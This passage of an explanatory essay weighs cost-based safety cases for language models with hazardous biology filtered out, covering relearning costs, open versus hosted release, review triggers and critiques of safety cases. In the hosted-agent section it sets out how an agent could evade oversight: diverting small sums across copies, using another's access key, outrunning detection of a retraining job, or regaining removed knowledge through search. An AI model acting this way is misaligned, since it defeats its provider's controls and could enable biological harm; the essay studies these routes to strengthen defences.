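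Cryptographers also start with far larger margins. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the 896-bit record. Erasing that margin would take about 35 halvings, or 23 years at eight months each. The hundredfold margin suggested earlier for relearning tests would last fewer than seven halvings, or about four and a half years. Cryptographers can restore a margin by choosing a longer key, with little burden on honest users, but nobody has found an equivalent for filtered models.

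Even so, cryptographers' forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that breaking a 129-digit challenge would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers did it in 1994 after six months of computing. The team that factored a 768-bit number in 2009 thought academics might well factor a 1,024-bit one within a decade, but the public record is still 896 bits.

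Sometimes a new discovery makes the old estimate obsolete. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had revealed mathematical flaws in part of the encryption used online. The flaws had been there from the start, so the affected systems had always been easier to attack than anyone thought. Someone could likewise discover a cheaper way to restore removed knowledge after a model has been public for years.

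### Released models and hosted models

Companies can replace the encryption on their servers, but not on a file that someone copied years ago, which stays only as secure as its original key. An open-weight model is similar because, as Commey notes, nobody can recall copied parameters.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to forecast C over the model's whole useful life. If that life is L months, the cost at release has to be at least

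C₀ = B × 2^(L/h).

Suppose again that the cost halves every eight months and the attacker has $10,000. A developer who expects people to use the model for five years needs a starting cost of about $1.8 million, or 181 times the attacker's budget. If the budget grows over those five years, the starting cost has to be higher. The developer can use a shorter forecast only by showing that attackers will have something better to use by the time it ends. The filter would then no longer prevent harm, even if undoing it were still expensive.

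The provider of a hosted model needs the claim to hold only until the next review. With reviews every six months and the same halving time, a starting cost of $16,800 would be enough against an attacker with $10,000. This works only if the weights stay secure and the provider is willing to withdraw the model when a review goes badly. A thief who copies the weights can wait for the cost to fall, like anyone who downloads an open model, so a case that covers theft needs the longer forecast.

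### Review dates and triggers

NIST set one date to discourage the use of RSA and a later one to forbid it. The same approach would suit a hosted model. In the hypothetical example, the cost of regaining the capability falls from $100,000 to about $21,000 after 18 months, which is roughly twice the attacker's budget. The provider could stop adding new customers then, and withdraw the model in month 26 unless a new relearning test supports a later date. Reviews every six months would show whether the forecast still holds.

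Fixed dates aren't enough, because the cost can drop between them. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged organisations to replace vulnerable encryption immediately. According to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would move away from P-256, a widely used standard. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

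A safety case can likewise name events that reopen it before the next review:

| Event | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a cheaper way to restore removed knowledge in any model | Repeat the relearning test with that method |
| Someone publishes data on all or part of the removed subject | Retrain on the new data and test the affected part separately |
| A more capable AI agent comes out | Ask the agent to restore the capability without expert help |
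| Chip rents fall by half | Recalculate the cost, with no new experiment |
| Another developer releases a similar model without the filter | Give both models the same proxy tasks |
| A restored copy appears online | Withdraw the claim |

The developer should decide in advance what counts as each event and who watches for it. Otherwise, someone who wants to keep the model running can argue that the latest paper doesn't apply. The developer should also store the code, the held-out questions and the reference model so that the relearning test is ready to rerun.

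A provider also needs something to switch to if it withdraws a model. An Anthropic model found a theoretical attack on some newer encryption methods. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers judged the attack far from practical but still recommended designing systems so that individual methods are quick to replace. For a hosted model, the equivalent might be an older, weaker model that can take over the same work. Without one, withdrawing the model would interrupt every customer's service, and the provider would be tempted to delay.

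Reviews are still useful for an open-weight model, even though the developer can't recall the weights. If a new test shows that the cost has fallen below the claimed budget, the developer can warn hosting sites and the institutions that hold the relevant data. It should also not reuse the argument for its next release.

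## What would a complete safety case look like for one model?

Suppose a developer has trained a language model with 100 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token). Before training, they deleted all the text they could find on one class of hazardous biology. They must now choose between publishing the weights and selling access to the model as an agent with web search and lasting memory. Each option needs its own safety case. All figures about this hypothetical model are assumptions.

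| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining needed to restore the biology | 1 billion tokens | Close to what the largest filtered protein model needed |
| Computation | 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 500 hours on one H100 chip | The formula used for earlier prices |
| Computing cost | $2,000 | $4 an hour |
| Original training | 10 trillion tokens | Invented |
| Safety margin | A factor of 100 | Past errors in claims about resistance to retraining |

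The first row is the least certain. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the *Deep Ignorance* results as showing recovery within 305 million tokens, which would cost about $600 here. If recovery instead took about 0.3% of the original training tokens, as it did for one of the protein models, it would cost about $60,000. Neither figure would change the outcome of either case below.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

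Goemans and colleagues wrote their safety case template in a format called Claims Arguments Evidence. It starts with a claim too broad to prove directly, such as "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". Arguments then break that claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

Goemans and colleagues mostly use two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each way of attacking a target. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, "the model is bad at finding software flaws" becomes "the model failed these hacking puzzles". Each step depends on a side-claim, for instance that the list of attacks is complete or that the puzzles resemble real work. In their template, they assume several of the side-claims about completeness without evidence.

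The developer also lists each defeater next to the claim it threatens, and either answers it or marks it as unresolved. One defeater in the template that applies directly to relearning tests is that a government may have better training data than the evaluators, so it could succeed at fine-tuning where they failed.

Feakins and colleagues point out a mistake in the template. Its claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence makes the claim true. A developer could easily repeat this mistake in a cost-based case by citing its testers' failure to restore the knowledge with $1 million as evidence that no attacker with $1 million can restore it. The developer also needs to argue that attackers have no cheaper method than the testers did.

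### The case for publishing the weights

The top claim might be that for two years after release, nobody with a budget of up to $1 million will be able to get this model to give dangerous help with the removed biology. The two years and the $1 million are assumptions too. The developer splits the claim into five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence offered | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The released model fails tests of the removed biology | Scores close to guessing, compared with an unfiltered reference model | Better prompts raise the scores |
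| A model that fails these tests can't give dangerous help | Expert opinion, and the scores of people with known skills | The tests are only a proxy for harm |
| Nobody with $1 million can restore the knowledge | Attacks by three outside teams | A team succeeds for $2,000 |
| Nobody can get the same help without retraining | Tests with scientific papers in the prompt, and a survey of other open models | The model answers correctly when someone gives it a paper |
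| All this stays true for two years | A forecast of each part of the cost | Someone publishes a dataset or a restored copy |

The third sub-claim, about the cost of retraining, fails first. The strongest defeater is a successful attack costing $2,000, which the assumptions predict. The claim still fails even with an assumed $50,000 added for data, especially since one person could pay it and share the restored model with everyone.

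The developer could lower the attacker budget in the claim, but with a hundredfold margin, an attack that succeeds for $2,000 supports a claim only against attackers with up to $20. A better filter would raise that limit, but only to a point. By the same formula, training an equivalent model from scratch would cost about $20 million, and restoring this one can't reasonably cost more. With the same margin, even a perfect filter would support a claim only against attackers with up to $200,000.

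To claim more, the developer would have to justify a smaller margin, which requires knowing more about the cheapest possible attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, says it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

The sub-claim about getting help without retraining is also hard to support. Casper and colleagues write that nobody has a tamper-resistant defence against attackers who give a model the missing information through search tools or documents.

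### The case for a hosted agent

The top claim might be that, for the next six months, the agent and its copies will not regain the removed biology knowledge, or the provider will stop them before they can use it. The claim must specify that the system includes search and memory. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticises Google DeepMind for leaving it unclear whether its claim covered the language model alone or also its memory and tools.

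The example also assumes that the provider runs 1,000 copies of the model, that each copy could divert one cent a day, and that the provider would notice within a day, so the copies could divert $10 in total before being noticed. It further assumes that no user can have more than 20 chips and that the provider needs 24 hours to detect and stop a training job. The developer still has to show that the model fails the biology tests and that the tests reflect real danger. The hosted case then adds four sub-claims.

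| Sub-claim | Evidence offered | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay on the provider's servers | Security audits and staged thefts | A government steals them |
| Retraining costs more than the copies could divert unnoticed | Spending records, and a failed attempt by the agent with $1,000 | The agent finds an access key that belongs to someone else |
| The provider would stop a retraining job in time | Staged attempts that the monitoring staff don't know about | A faster method finishes before anyone responds |
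| The agent can't regain the knowledge by reading, remembering or asking another model | Tests with the agent's own tools | The agent finds a paper and reads it |

Both sub-claims about retraining hold under these assumptions. Retraining takes 200 times the budget that could be spent unnoticed, so the sub-claim about budget holds even with a hundredfold margin. The sub-claim about time has a thin margin, because the 500 chip-hours take 25 hours on 20 chips, only an hour longer than the provider needs to stop the job. A method that needed a tenth of the computation would finish in two and a half hours, long before the provider could stop it.

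The sub-claim about reading fails first and has the strongest defeater. The provider gave the agent a search tool, and reading a paper costs less than a cent and involves no training job to detect. Casper and colleagues give one reason to doubt this defeater, which is that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers to specialist questions online, so a model with no background in a subject may also search badly. But they describe comparing such models on complex real tasks as an open challenge, so the provider would have to run that experiment before relying on their argument.

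*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar defeater for Google DeepMind's argument that its model lacked the stealth to do severe harm. Tools, memory and accumulated context might give a deployed model abilities that the tested model lacked. The paper rates this defeater as high in severity and still open. The defeater is probably more serious for missing knowledge than for stealth, because search tools supply information.

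The provider could block searches on the removed subject and filter what enters the agent's memory. This might work well, but it would make the case mainly a control argument. Barrett and colleagues say that Google DeepMind's inability case was arguably a control case too, because it assumed the company's own oversight of its systems. A customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight. In the example, a customer could accidentally bypass the block on web searches by connecting the agent to a library of scientific papers.

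### The three cost claims compared

| Claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it | Result for the assumed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost exceeds any plausible attacker's budget | Failed attacks by independent teams with the full weights, a justified limit on what anyone willing to share a restored copy could spend, and a check for substitutes | One affordable attack, a restored copy online, or an unfiltered model of similar ability | Fails, because retraining costs $2,000 |
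| The cost exceeds what a deployed agent could spend unnoticed | Spending records across all copies, and failed attempts by the agent with its own tools and a much larger budget | The agent regains the capability through search, memory or another model | Holds for retraining, fails for reading |
| The provider would detect an attempt | Secure weights, and varied staged attempts with measured detection and response times | A staged attempt that finishes before the provider stops it, or a theft of the weights | Holds narrowly for retraining, fails for reading |

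### Harms that need no removed knowledge

Many harms don't require anything the filter removed. An agent could talk an employee into revealing a password, or write a program that deletes a company's files. A developer can't remove persuasion or programming without ruining the product, because the model uses the same skills to explain things to customers and fix their software. Because the model keeps these skills, the reacquisition cost for these harms is zero.

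Accidents show how much damage is possible without rare knowledge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two examples, though it uses them to show that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. An agent with permission to release software could do similar damage even if its developer had thoroughly filtered biology out of its training data.

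Goemans and colleagues deal with this by giving each kind of risk its own safety case under one overall objective. They add a side-claim that the list of risks is complete and that the acceptable ones don't add up to an unacceptable total. The developer in the example can do the same, but then neither of the two cases shows that the model is safe, because they cover only one class of biology.

### A test score is only a proxy for harm

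Even within that class, a low score doesn't guarantee a low risk. A multiple-choice test measures whether the model can recognise facts, but an attacker may need help planning an experiment or working out why it failed. A filtered model might be good at both tasks, because they depend partly on general reasoning and on ordinary biology that the developer kept. The test could also overstate the risk, since a restored model could pass it and still be useless in a laboratory. The $2,000 is therefore the cost of regaining a test score, which may differ from the cost of regaining the ability to help an attacker.

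Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for proxy tasks in general. Evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and a total score may hide abilities that are dangerous in combination. Filtering adds another problem, because if the same experts design the filter and the test, they may overlook the same part of the subject in both. The model will then fail the test while still knowing that part. People who haven't seen the filter should therefore write the test.

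Trials with people would be better evidence than a test score. Novices could attempt a safe laboratory task with either the filtered or the unfiltered model. Goemans and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and that volunteers may not share real attackers' motives or practical constraints.

### Do AI safety cases deserve the name?

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases rely on the reputation of engineering safety cases but leave out much of the practice behind it. Engineers identify hazards at the start, eliminate those they can, reduce the others, and keep the argument up to date until they retire the system. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms a decision. The developer in the example would deserve that criticism if they saw the $2,000 result and then rewrote the claim to cover only attackers with $20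 to spend.

Their own example of the engineering approach concerns chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge. The developer can't remove all of it from the training data, which is too large, so they train the model on human feedback and then train it to reason about safety rules before it answers. The person responsible accepts whatever risk remains. This is sensible for a hosted model. But anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo both kinds of training, so most of the protection for an open-weight model would have to come from the filter.

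Engineering practice also deals mostly with hazards, such as cracks in a wing, that don't adapt to defences the way attackers do. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. A cost-based case is largely a security argument, so following their advice would improve the process but wouldn't supply the missing lower limit on the cost of an attack.

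Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, doesn't expect companies to write safety cases that hold up against the most worrying risks, and thinks a company unable to write a good one would very likely go ahead anyway. Asking researchers to argue that a model is safe may also make them worse at noticing danger. Greenblatt would prefer risk reports, which collect the evidence for and against danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should have to prove their models safe, which a risk report might not make them do, but expects that insisting on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones.

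Anthropic has since moved in that direction. It had committed that once its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, along with an implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers the highest standards of protection against theft impossible at present. That would make it hard for a hosted case to cover theft by the most capable governments.

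Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still recommends that frontier developers make a "strong argument" that using a model or stealing its weights won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but says it can't commit to doing so regardless of what competitors do. The measures it lists for its own models are mostly controls, such as access limits and classifiers that screen conversations.

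The way doubts compound also supports the sceptics. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the five sub-claims in the open-weight case, and the doubts are independent. The reviewer can then be only 59% sure (0.9⁵) that all five are true. The other 41% isn't the probability of harm, because a false sub-claim doesn't mean that a disaster will follow. To be 99.9% sure of all five, the reviewer would have to be 99.98% sure of each, and no existing relearning test comes close to giving that much confidence.

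### What a cost-based case is still good for

If the critics are right, the developer can still use the safety case for smaller decisions. In the example, the case gives a good reason not to rely on the filter when publishing the weights. It also shows that a hosted agent would keep far more of the filter's benefit without web search or lasting memory than with both.

Barrett and colleagues found a similar use when they tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to deploy an AI coding agent. They couldn't make a convincing case for deployment, so they asked instead whether the company should invest in more controls and evidence, which needed a less demanding case.

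The developer could also give the case to customers to use as part of their own safety cases. Makers of safety-critical parts commonly state the conditions under which a safety claim holds, and Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. Here, the conditions might be that the customer doesn't give the model web access or connect it to outside documents. Barrett and colleagues think an inability case that makes no assumptions about oversight would be very useful to companies building on a model, though they doubt such arguments will remain viable for the most capable systems.

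The results could also go in a risk report, where Greenblatt suggests developers could include a safety case for others to criticise. A successful attack costing $2,000 is then useful evidence of danger, and the developer doesn't have to explain it away.

Feakins and colleagues describe a British rule that gives a further reason to filter. The rule requires the people responsible for a system to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. O'Brien and colleagues' most computationally demanding filter added less than 1% to training computation. If a filter that adds so little computation stops even some attackers without making the model much less useful, the rule favours using it, though the filter alone wouldn't justify publishing the weights.
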